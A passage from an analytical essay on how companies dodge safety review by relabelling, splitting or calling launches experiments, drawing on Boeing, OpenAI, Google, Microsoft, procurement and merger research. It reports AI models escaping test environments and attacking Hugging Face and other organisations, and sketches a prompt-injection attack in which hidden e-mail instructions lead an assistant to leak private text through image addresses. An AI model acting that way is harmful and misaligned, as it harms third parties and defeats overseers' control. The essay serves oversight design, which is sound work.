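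A lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she said "No". Her sworn answer is evidence that the exemption did not exist as Altman described it, but weaker evidence that he knew this. He might have misunderstood a conversation with Kwon, and Kwon's confusion would fit a misunderstanding as well as a lie.

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports the testimony but includes no reply from Altman or OpenAI on this point. OpenAI argued that Musk brought the lawsuit mainly to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. This concerns Musk's motives and doesn't contradict Murati's testimony, although she also now runs a company that competes with OpenAI.

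### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

In April 2025 OpenAI released its model GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which it usually reports a model's safety tests. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and needed no card.

The label may have been honest, since "frontier" usually refers to the most capable models and a company can release a new model that is less capable than its best one. But OpenAI decided both what the word meant and whether its own model fit it. The missing system card doesn't prove that review was skipped, because a company can test a model and publish nothing. The case shows how much can depend on one word, but it is not good evidence of circumvention.

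### The dispute over California's SB 53

A company with two safety frameworks can disagree with outsiders about which one a launch has to satisfy. California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it commits to rating each new model from tier one to tier three on each of four risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

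In September the Midas Project, which had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year. Since May, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The system cards for these releases contain no tiers and no sections on the four categories, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

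OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It says the newer document explains how its existing practices correspond to what regulators require. If so, OpenAI might reasonably use a result under the older framework in place of a tier under the newer one.

That reading works better for some risks than for others. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, and readers can roughly translate that rating into a tier. But according to Midas, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so OpenAI would have no older result to use for that risk. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally and not published them, in which case the dispute is about disclosure. OpenAI disputes the allegation, which, as Forlini reports it, concerns what the company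 left out of its documents. It could be true even if nobody chose the older framework to avoid the newer one.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The reported grounds are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and no court has tested the allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

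Part of California's case against OpenAI concerns how the company described its tests. The state says OpenAI assured the public that the tests ran under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A ruling on these claims might not decide whether OpenAI should have published risk tiers.

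### Checks that don't rely on the name

A company can write its rule around what a system can do, so that the choice of name matters less.

| Launch | Word that decides whether review applies | Question about what the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | "New function" | How far, and at what speeds, can the software move the stabiliser without a pilot's command? |
| GPT-4.1 | "Frontier" | Does the model do better on tests of dangerous abilities than any model already reviewed? |
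| Invented developer's e-mail feature | "Maintenance" | Can the model send anything that it couldn't send last month? |

The invented developer already asks whether a change gives a model a new ability to act, but the product team answers the question itself. Software could answer part of it instead, by comparing the model's tools and permissions before and after each change and opening a review case whenever any were added. A team that filed its e-mail feature as "maintenance of the mail connector" would still get a case, because the permission to send e-mail is new.

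The comparison would miss a more capable model running with the same permissions, so replacing the model needs its own review trigger, such as a fixed set of tests that someone outside the team runs. Triggers like these also catch harmless changes, and reviewers need a quick way to dismiss those changes.

For every change that a team declares out of scope, the company can also require a written scope decision. Half a page is enough if it gives:

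- what the system can do after the change that it couldn't do before
- the part of the rule that puts the change out of scope
- who decided this, and when
- what later change would reopen the decision.

The last item addresses the 2016 MCAS redesign. If Boeing had told the training group in writing that its description of MCAS held only for high-speed turns and stabilizer movements of up to 0.6 degrees, the redesign would have automatically reopened the question.

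Someone outside the team also has to read the written decision before the launch. Boeing's staff recorded their reasoning in an official database, but this didn't stop them and mainly helped investigators seven years later. People who know an outsider will read their reasoning will be less candid about their motives, so the reader should concentrate on the first item, which she can test against the software.

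That reader can be a second signatory, who must agree before the team can treat a change as out of scope. At ten minutes each, checking the invented developer's 850 declarations would take about 142 hours a year, or 18 working days. If 85 of the declarations are wrong and the signatory recognises six in ten of them, another 51 changes would go to review, and the share of in-scope changes that are reviewed would rise from 64 to 86 per cent. The reviewers would have a third more work. Without more staff, the queue would lengthen and give teams a new reason to avoid review.

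Boeing had a kind of second signatory, the Authorized Representative, who was a Boeing employee. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal compliance action over "undue pressure" on Boeing employees doing this kind of work. A signatory should therefore not report to anyone responsible for the launch date.

Boeing later made a similar change when it moved its engineers and technical pilots out of the business units' chain of command and put them under its chief engineer. Even so, in May 2024 the government found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

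Exemptions need a different check, which is to ask the person who supposedly granted them. Murati did this with Kwon, and an OpenAI board member did something similar by asking for the records behind a claimed approval of GPT-4. Asking is easier for a chief technology officer than for a junior engineer, who would in effect be questioning the chief executive's word. A company can spare the engineer this by not counting any exemption until the person who granted it has personally entered it in the record.

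Routine confirmation would catch a misunderstanding as well as a lie, and nobody would have to decide which it was. It would not stop a general counsel from granting an exemption she should have refused, but the company would know who had granted it and could ask her why.

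## Launches split into pieces below the threshold

A team that can't plausibly rename a launch can make it smaller instead. Any threshold gives teams a reason to do this, because the full cost of review applies as soon as a launch crosses it. At the invented developer, a launch to more than 10,000 users waits for the 15-day review, and the delay costs $300,000. A team planning to launch to 10,001 users can avoid the whole cost and launch immediately by dropping one user. Economists call a jump in cost like this a notch.

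A team can avoid review of a much larger launch by splitting it into tests below the threshold. If it releases a feature for 36,000 users as four weekly tests of 9,000, the last group gets the feature 15 working days after the first, the same day a reviewed launch would have reached everyone. But the average user waits seven and a half working days instead of 15, and no reviewer can refuse the launch.

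Releasing in stages is also good engineering. If a fault shows up among the first 9,000 users, the team can fix it before it reaches the other 27,000. A team can keep that benefit by sending the whole launch to review once and then releasing it in stages, so the problem is the missing review. The sequence of four releases alone doesn't show why the team split the launch.

### Why the parts look safer than the whole

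Suppose the feature seriously harms one user in 20,000. Each release to 9,000 users then has a 36 per cent chance of harming at least one of them, and the four releases together have an 83 per cent chance. Splitting the launch leaves the risk to each user unchanged, but someone who judged each release separately would correctly conclude that it would probably harm no one.

The combined risk of a split launch exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts when the parts affect each other. If the feature lets users' assistants send each other messages, four isolated groups of 9,000 users contain about 162 million possible pairs. A single group of 36,000 contains about 648 million, so a harmful message could pass between four times as many pairs.

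Teams can also split a launch by function. Suppose one release lets an assistant read a customer's e-mail, and the next lets it display images from any web address. Neither adds a feature for sending data. Once both are out, an attacker can e-mail the customer hidden instructions for the assistant to copy private text into the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the assistant fetches the image, it sends the text to that server. A reviewer who saw only one of the releases might reasonably approve it.

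### Czech contracts below a tendering threshold

The best measurements of how people respond to thresholds come from public purchasing and mergers. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006 that let public bodies choose which firms to invite to bid for contracts with an anticipated value below a new threshold. Contracts above the threshold still required more open procedures. The officials who wanted the contract estimated its value themselves, much as a product team estimates its own number of users.

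The detailed figures here come from an earlier draft, Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), and the published figures may differ. The draft uses records of more than 45,000 procurements between 2005 and 2010, worth about $52 billion. Palguta and Pertold sorted the contracts into narrow bands by value and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each band, leaving out the bands just below the threshold. They used the curve to estimate how many contracts would have fallen in those bands without the threshold, then compared that estimate with the actual number.

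They found 581 more construction contracts below the threshold than the curve predicted, 501 more for services and 282 more for goods. The excess in construction was more than nine times the number predicted for an average band in that range. Together, the extra contracts made up 11 per cent of those that used the new simplified procedure.

A smooth curve can mislead if officials favour round numbers, so Palguta and Pertold also compared the distributions before and after the reform. The effects were smaller but still large. In the last band below the threshold, the number of contracts rose by 156 per cent for construction, 113 per cent for goods and 182 per cent for services. Between 2007 and 2010, construction contracts kept bunching at the threshold while building prices changed, which makes it unlikely that the government happened to need many projects of that size.

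Officials might have wanted to save their organisation time, save themselves effort, or steer work to an ally. To look for signs of steering, the researchers checked who won the contracts. Czech law then allowed companies to issue shares that left no record of their owners, and these anonymous firms became about three times as likely to win the manipulated contracts. In the draft, construction prices just below the threshold were also 8.9 percentage points higher, relative to the anticipated value, for anonymous firms than for traceable ones.

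This is good evidence that some officials were favouring somebody, since saving time doesn't require a supplier with hidden owners. It doesn't show which officials, and the researchers could not rule out efficiency as the reason for some of the contracts. An excess of contracts below the threshold also doesn't show whether an official split a large project or wrote down a lower estimate for a single one.

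### Telling splitting from a lower estimate

Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, tried to distinguish two ways that buyers in Colombia keep purchases below a threshold. In their example, a purchase is worth $7,250 and the threshold is $7,112. The buyer can restate the value as $6,900 (shifting) or make two purchases of $4,000 (splitting). They say Colombian law forbids splitting but not shifting.

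Shifting moves contracts from just above the threshold to just below it, so the total number of contracts stays the same. Splitting increases the total, and the pieces can come from projects far above the threshold. To find out which happened, the researchers used about 120,000 Colombian national government contracts from 2018 to March 2024. Thresholds in Colombia depend on a public body's annual budget, so the researchers could compare bodies of similar size that faced different thresholds.

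At the lower threshold, the excess of contracts below the line was 60 per cent of the comparison group's contracts, and the shortage above it was 57 per cent. This near match fits purchases shifting from above the line to below it. At the higher threshold, the shortage was 48 per cent and the excess only 27 per cent, so some purchases had apparently moved further away or never happened.

They also searched for split contracts directly, by grouping contracts from the same buyer that were of the same type, came within seven days of each other, differed by no more than about a week in duration and were within 30 per cent of each other in value. The researchers call this method naive, because a careful official can make the pieces unequal or spread them over the year. The results at the higher threshold were hard to interpret. The distribution suggested splitting, but the contracts the rule identified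 as split did not clearly bunch there. The study is a working paper with some checks still to do, and I would put more weight on its distinction between the forms than on its estimate of how common each one is.

Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm from the manipulation around the lower threshold. For example, the number of bidders and the variety of winners didn't fall. This may differ from the Czech result partly because Colombian contracts on both sides of a threshold require an auction, whereas the Czech reform let officials pick the bidders. For an AI developer, the comparison suggests that avoiding a full review does less harm if a smaller launch still gets a basic check.

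### Mergers after the notification threshold rose

US companies must notify the government of a large merger and wait before completing it. In 2001 Congress raised the notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses this change to study what companies do when a review no longer applies to them.

*Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (Wollmann, 2018) reports that notifications of newly exempt deals fell from an average of 1,732 a year to five, and investigations of them from about 160 a year to 12. Mergers rise and fall with the economy, so Wollmann compared deals between companies in the same industry with other deals, both below and above the new threshold, before and after 2001. He estimated that the change led to 324 more mergers a year between companies in the same industry.

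Those companies didn't have to split anything because the law now exempted their deals, so the result measures how much the prospect of review had discouraged them and can't show circumvention. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) raises three other objections. Companies may have pursued small deals because they were cheaper to complete, or to avoid a mistaken challenge. The industry categories are much broader than actual markets, so two firms in one category may not be rivals. And the government blocked only 13 mergers a year before the change and nine after, too few to show whether many deals it would have stopped went ahead.

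Later research found something closer to deliberate avoidance. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), Kepler, Naiker and Stewart describe an abnormal number of US deals just below the threshold between 2001 and 2019. The government raises the threshold every year, and the cluster of deals moved with it. They found no cluster at the following year's threshold, and none in the hotel and property industries, where deals are always exempt. These checks make it hard to explain the cluster as a general preference for certain prices.

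The companies stayed below the threshold mostly through the terms of a single deal. Buyers paid a lower price up front and compensated the sellers in other ways, such as a job for the acquired company's chief executive or later payments tied to results. An AI team could similarly launch to 9,900 named accounts, each shared by several people.

The merger law already forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification, and Wollmann had presumed that violations would bring very large penalties. The bunching of deals below the threshold suggests some companies did so anyway.

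Companies can also avoid notice by leaving numbers unpublished. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found that about 60 per cent of some 123,000 mergers had no published value, so his 2019 study had left them out. After 2001, mergers without a published value grew nearly 50 per cent relative to the others, and the growth was concentrated in deals between companies in the same industry. Lawyers had warned clients that an announcement could attract the authorities' attention. A developer that can't find the user count for a launch should not assume that the launch was small.

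Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* shows how small acquisitions of kidney dialysis clinics can add up to a large harm. A local market might have two clinics worth $3–5 million each. Buying one looks trivial, but if the buyer already owns the other, patients are left with no alternative. The paper examines about 4,000 changes in clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. When companies had to report acquisitions that would greatly concentrate a local market, the regulator made them sell clinics in nearly 90 per cent of the most extreme cases. The rate stayed close to zero for acquisitions that were exempt from reporting.

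After acquisitions that were exempt from review and greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points, from 86 per cent. The clinics were small to begin with, so this isn't evidence that buyers split their deals to escape review, but it shows why a reviewer needs to know what a new piece of a launch will be added to.

### How to test for bunching

A developer can look for the same pattern in its launch records. Suppose that in one year the invented developer has 48 launches to 9,000–10,000 users and 12 to 10,000–11,000. If the threshold had no effect and a launch was equally likely to fall in either band, each band should have about 30 of the 60 launches.

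If each of 60 launches has an even chance of falling on either side, the number in the lower band has a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.9 launches. The lower band has 18 more launches than expected, or about 4.6 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a number this high less than once in 500,000 years of launches.

Most companies have more small launches than large ones, though, so an even split is often the wrong expectation. The analyst should estimate the normal decline from bands further from the threshold, as Palguta and Pertold did, and repeat the calculation.

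| Normal pattern from one band to the next | Expected in the lower and upper bands | Standard deviation | How far 48 is above the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decline | 30 and 30 | 3.9 | 4.6 deviations |
| Falls by 10 per cent | 31.6 and 28.4 | 3.9 | 4.2 deviations |
| Falls by half | 40 and 20 | 3.7 | 2.2 deviations |

A modest decline hardly matters, but a steep one would turn an overwhelming result into a merely suspicious one.

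Round numbers are the most likely innocent cause of an excess below the threshold. In Wollmann's merger data, 293 deals were valued at exactly $50 million, while the narrow bands on either side held ten or fewer each. At the invented developer, a team that picks 10,000 users because it is a round number avoids review by accident. If 20 of the 48 launches just below the threshold had exactly 10,000 users, removing them would leave 28 there and 12 just above, and the excess would shrink to 2.5 standard deviations.

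Launches can also bunch just below the threshold because of a software default. If the developer has 950,000 users and its release tool starts every launch at 1 per cent, many launches will reach 9,500 people. Launches exempt from the rule would bunch at the same number, so comparing them would reveal the default's effect. As a better test, the developer could move the threshold to 8,000. If the bunch moves too, teams are responding to the rule.

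The calculation also treats the 60 launches as independent, although the pieces of a split launch are related. Twelve launches split into four pieces each would account for all 48. An analyst should therefore group releases of the same feature before counting, and report the totals with and without grouping.

Even a clear result can't show which of the 48 teams avoided review. Some will have cut a launch to 9,900 users and never expanded it, which the rule allows. The test also misses a team that divides 36,000 users into six groups of 6,000, since none of the groups is near the threshold. A clear result justifies opening the files on those 48 launches to look for related releases, but it would be unfair to discipline anybody based on it alone.

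### Rules about purpose and rules about effect

The US Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, has long barred officials from splitting a large requirement into smaller purchases merely to use simpler procedures. Because of the word "merely", an official who can give any other reason for the split, such as separate delivery dates, has a defence, so an investigator needs evidence of motive.

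EU environmental law puts more weight on the combined effect. In *Commission v Ireland* (case C-392/96, 1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered Irish rules that required an environmental assessment for projects such as peat extraction and forestry only above a certain area. The court held that a country can't set thresholds by size alone if this exempts projects that, taken together, are likely to have significant effects. The country must make sure that developers can't get around the law by splitting projects.

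The court was also concerned about different developers planting forests near each other, each within the limit. The land would suffer the same damage even if nobody had split a project or intended to avoid assessment. A launch rule modelled on this would add up releases by different teams, and wouldn't require reviewers to prove that the teams had planned to avoid review.

### What AI rules do with accumulated change

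AI models often change after release, so a rule that applies only to large changes can miss a series of smaller ones. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If a company makes two modifications that each use a fifth of that computing power, it exceeds the threshold only if the two are counted together.

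Computing power is also a poor measure of some changes. Giving a model access to customers' bank accounts may require no training at all.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). It also called for tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval to six months. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the 2024 wording still shows how to write a trigger that resists splitting, because it compared each model with the last one that was fully assessed.

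Whether a series of small updates triggers an assessment depends on which earlier model the developer compares them with. Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then releases five updates, each with 40 per cent more effective compute than the one before. If the developer compares each update with the previous release, none comes near a fourfold increase, and it never has to test again. If it compares each update with the model it fully assessed, the fourth has 3.8 times as much effective compute and the fifth has 5.4 times, which triggers an assessment.

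OpenAI moved from a numerical threshold towards judgement. Its draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version covers an incremental update if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and a change in how people can use an existing model if it makes the earlier safety reports out of date. A team can't aim just below "unexpectedly large" as precisely as it can aim below a doubling. But someone still has to decide whether several small gains add up to a large one, and an analyst can't run a bunching test without a numerical threshold.

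### A rule that adds up related launches

The invented developer could replace its 10,000-user threshold with this:

> Before each release, add up the users of all related releases since the last review, or in the past 12 months if there has been no review. Include releases planned for the next six months. Releases are related if they use the same model, or one derived from it, for the same purpose, even if different teams make them. Count each user once. If the total is above 10,000 or unknown, or if the releases together give the model a new ability to act, review them as one launch before going further.

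Under this rule, the team planning to reach 36,000 users needs a review before it releases to the first 9,000. If it hides the plan, its second release would bring the total to 18,000, and the launch system blocks it. The team has still exposed 9,000 people to an unreviewed feature, but it can't reach the other 27,000 without a review.

Software can find most related releases from the model's identifier, the shared code and the accounts that received them. Someone outside the team should decide doubtful cases, because the team could otherwise separate two releases by renaming one. If the 48 launches just below the threshold were really 12 launches, each split into four, the rule would add 12 reviews to the current 150, or 8 per cent. It would add more if the software grouped many harmless changes together, so reviewers should be free to split a group when its parts are unrelated.

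A team could still release a feature to 9,000 users, wait a year and release it to 9,000 more. It could also restart the user count by switching to an unrelated model. The number of users should never be the only trigger for review, because a feature for 200 users can be dangerous if those users run power stations.

The e-mail and image releases would probably go unreviewed as well, because two teams might build them for different purposes and neither release alone gives the model a new ability to act. Dropping "for the same purpose" from the rule would catch them, but then almost all of the developer's 1,000 changes a year would count towards the same total and need review. The developer would do better to keep a list of risky combinations, such as access to private data together with any way to contact an outside server, and to check the finished product against it whenever either part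 of a combination changes. The list would cover only combinations somebody has already thought of, so specialists would still need to examine a random sample of products in use.

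## Launches labelled as experiments, previews or internal use

A team can avoid review by claiming that it hasn't launched anything yet. It calls the release an experiment, a preview or internal testing, and many review rules exempt such releases or require less of them. This description may well be accurate at first. But then more people get access, some of them start to depend on the system, and nobody checks whether the exemption still applies.

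### Why small tests deserve lighter review

Reviewers need to know how people will use a system, and they can learn part of that only by letting some people use it. Suppose the invented developer has a new feature with one fault that gives a badly wrong answer to one user in 50, and another that seriously harms one user in 20,000 each month. A one-month trial with 500 people would almost certainly reveal the first fault, with only a 2.5 per cent chance that the second would harm anyone. Making this team wait 15 days for a full review would delay evidence that the reviewers could use.

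The team might call a release an experiment however many people use it and however long it runs, but the risk is low only if few people use it for a short time. If the team leaves the feature on for the same 500 people for two years, the chance of serious harm rises to 45 per cent. If it turns the feature on for 50,000 people, the chance is 92 per cent in the first month.

A test without incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If none of n users is harmed, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of harm is below about 3 ÷ n. For 500 users that limit is one in 167, and the serious fault in this example is 120 times rarer than that. The developer would need 60,000 users without an injury to show by testing alone that the rate was below one in 20,000. A small test is a good way to find common faults before a review, but it can't replace specialists who look for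 rare ones.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". The test was apparently still running two years later. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the reply was genuine, but found it similar to replies other users got from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot in February 2023. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

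In 2022, Microsoft used GPT-4 in tests in India before OpenAI had released the model. The two companies' Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review it first. OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet that summarised a New Yorker investigation. Microsoft first denied testing GPT-4 in India, then later confirmed it.

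Microsoft's statements would be consistent if it started the test with weaker models and added GPT-4 later. This is an inference, but such a change is easy to miss because the website, the users and the test's name can all stay the same while the model becomes much more capable.

Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test by chance. As she left a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to a New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI.

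What Altman knew at the time is less clear. Madhyamam reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test when it happened, but somebody at OpenAI must have known of the plan, because they advised against it. The board had a second reason to doubt what it was told. In winter 2022, Altman told directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

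Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI employee who testified about the test in May 2026, thought that the model posed no major risk and that the precedent mattered more, CryptoRank reported. The lack of major risk is the best defence of Microsoft, but it relies on hindsight, because the safety board's review was how the companies were supposed to find out whether the model was risky. If they excused a skipped review whenever nothing went wrong, teams would have no reason to wait for one.

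KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury in that trial sided with OpenAI. But the verdict doesn't settle who knew about the test in India, because Elon Musk's complaint was that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves from a charity.

### Google's experimental releases

On 21 March 2023, Google opened its chatbot Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain and called it an early experiment. That April, Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the New York Times that two of Google's reviewers had recommended blocking the release. According to their sources, the head of the review team, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the risks.

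Gennai disputed this, telling the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said that, because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to release it. Google said it had limited the release because of such internal debates.

If Gennai's account is right, calling Bard an experiment meant that reviewers could list its risks but could not recommend against launching it. That limit might be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred volunteers. But in May, seven weeks after the launch, Google dropped the waiting list and opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories while still calling it an experiment. A company that limits its reviewers' powers because a launch is small should restore those powers before it expands the launch.

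On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" and without a model card, Google's counterpart to OpenAI's system card. Within a week, it had offered the model to all users of its free Gemini app. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety, but hadn't published a card because the release was experimental and would do so when the model became generally available. It published one on 16 April, about two months before it declared the model generally available.

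In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety reporting promise it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had checked the model. As with GPT-4.1, a missing document doesn't show that Google skipped a review. But Google decided when to publish safety results based on whether it called a model "experimental". Engineers use that label to warn customers that a model may change without notice, which has little to do with how many people the model could harm.

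### Facebook's research app

Apple reviews the apps in its App Store, but it lets companies install their own apps on employees' iPhones without that review. The company gets a special certificate and agrees to use it only for its staff. In January 2019, TechCrunch reported that Facebook had used its certificate to distribute an app called Facebook Research to the public. Facebook paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install the app, which could record nearly everything they did online on their phones.

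Apple called this a clear breach of their agreement and revoked the certificate, which also disabled the apps Facebook's real employees used until Apple restored it about a day later. Facebook said that the programme was not secret, that participants had given permission, and that fewer than 5 per cent were teenagers, all with signed parental consent. It later told a US senator that teenagers made up about 18 per cent of everyone who had ever taken part.

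Facebook argued that the users had consented, but Apple's objection was that they did not work for Facebook, as its rule required. An auditor can check this part of an "internal use" claim unusually easily, just by comparing the list of accounts with the list of employees.

### When staff rely on a model that is still under test

Cases are harder when all the users really are employees. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why such use can be riskier than a public release of the same model. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, designed to comply with any request. Staff may let the model change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, and some staff can rewrite its instructions. Customers and outside researchers don't see the results.

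The usual user thresholds don't capture how many people internal use can affect. Suppose 200 engineers at the invented developer try out a new coding model. They will never reach the limit of 10,000 users, but if they let the model write code for the main product, its mistakes can reach all 950,000 customers.

The test also has no obvious end date. In the first week, the engineers give the model old problems and compare its answers with known solutions. In the fourth week, one of them uses an answer in real work because it is good. By the tenth week, the team has planned its next release assuming the model will write half of it. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass from experimental use to "operational reliance" without any moment that is clearly a deployment. The engineers may still be collecting test results by then, so they can call their work research and be partly right.

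Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to decide when a model needs review. A rule could depend on the model's function: whether it does important work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria address what matters, but outsiders can't easily check them. Alternatively, a rule could limit the total computing power a model uses before review. Auditors could verify that from logs, although the amount of computing power used isn't a reliable measure of danger.

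A company can use both checks more easily than a regulator can, because it has the logs and can ask the staff. The hypothetical developer might estimate that its coding tests need 5,000 hours of computing time and allow the engineers that much without a full review. If they use 60,000 hours, they are almost certainly doing something other than testing. The company could also ask what would happen if it switched the model off tomorrow. If it would lose only some test results, the model is still being tested, but if it would have to postpone a release, it already relies on the model and should review it.

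Kwon and Casper warn that strict limits could also burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive so that they can learn to detect deception. Requiring a launch review for every such model would slow down researchers whose results the reviewers need. These researchers could have standing permission for this work, provided that their models can't reach the company's real code or customer data.

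A definition based on who has access can also miss internal uses of a model that is already public. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as use exclusively within the developing organisation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead define it by whether the model does "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can already use the model. A review of a customer chatbot would not have covered what the same model could do with permission to change the next model's training data, but a team might argue that the released model has passed its review and needs no other.

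### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for research. One covers systems that developers build and use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. As Kwon and Casper read it, this exemption should not cover a model that speeds up commercial product development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. It excludes tests in real-world conditions, so a company can't rely on it by calling a public release a test.

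The act counts a system as "put into service" when a developer supplies it for its own use, which suggests that the act covers internal deployment. This is less certain for general-purpose models, because the relevant clause mentions only models "placed on the market". Kwon and Casper argue that the act covers these models too, citing a recital, part of the act's introductory text, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own, and no court has tested this reading.

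California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might therefore argue that a limited preview is not a deployment. The law covers internal use separately. Large developers must review their risk assessments when they decide whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

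New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly the same provisions on internal use and also requires large developers to register with the state. Neither law defines "extensively", which Kwon and Casper note could refer to the length or volume of use, or how much the company relies on the results, so a developer decides for itself when a test has become extensive use. The states receive summaries rather than the underlying test data, and neither law gives them an independent way to check them against what happened inside the company.

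An internal safety team can still use these laws. It can ask the company to define "extensively" in writing before the next model is ready, for example as use by more than 50 staff or any permission to change production code. Staff can then argue about the definition when no particular launch depends on it.

### What developers check before staff get access

Anthropic has used a review similar to OpenAI's alignment evaluation for Astra. It held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to an early version of its Mythos model, according to the model's 2026 system card. A day is long enough to find an obvious tendency to damage the company's systems, and few teams would go to much trouble to avoid so short a wait.

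Companies have a strong reason to keep these checks short. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Mythos made its staff four times as productive on average. If that self-reported figure is right, each employee would lose the equivalent of 45 days' work during a 15-day wait. Anthropic also said that staff used the model widely in the later stages of its development, so much of the internal use happened while the model was still unfinished in the ordinary sense.

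A company that does only a short check before giving access relies more on monitoring afterwards. Anthropic let David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spend three weeks attacking part of its monitoring and security systems for internal agents, and he found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that a company shouldn't shorten its initial review on the assumption that monitoring will catch whatever the review misses.

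Safety tests can also do harm. Two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a 2026 New York Times report. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

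The employees spoke anonymously, and nobody can say whether the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the attack. OpenAI says it takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models also escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. A capability test gives a model difficult tasks and tools to attempt them, and may leave out safeguards that a finished product would have. A rule that exempts testing from review therefore needs a separate check on the test environment.

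Charnock and colleagues list facts that developers should disclose about models in internal use, including the tasks a model does, how long it works without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. Their aim is to inform regulators and the public, but a company could also track the same information monthly. If a model worked alone for minutes at a time in March but for days in June, the March review does not cover its current use.

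### A test for a real experiment

A release is an experiment if its team can show six things before it starts:

- **A stated question.** The team writes down what it wants to learn and what result would change its plans.
- **A cap on users and permissions.** Software enforces both limits, because a model used by ten people can still do damage if it may delete files.
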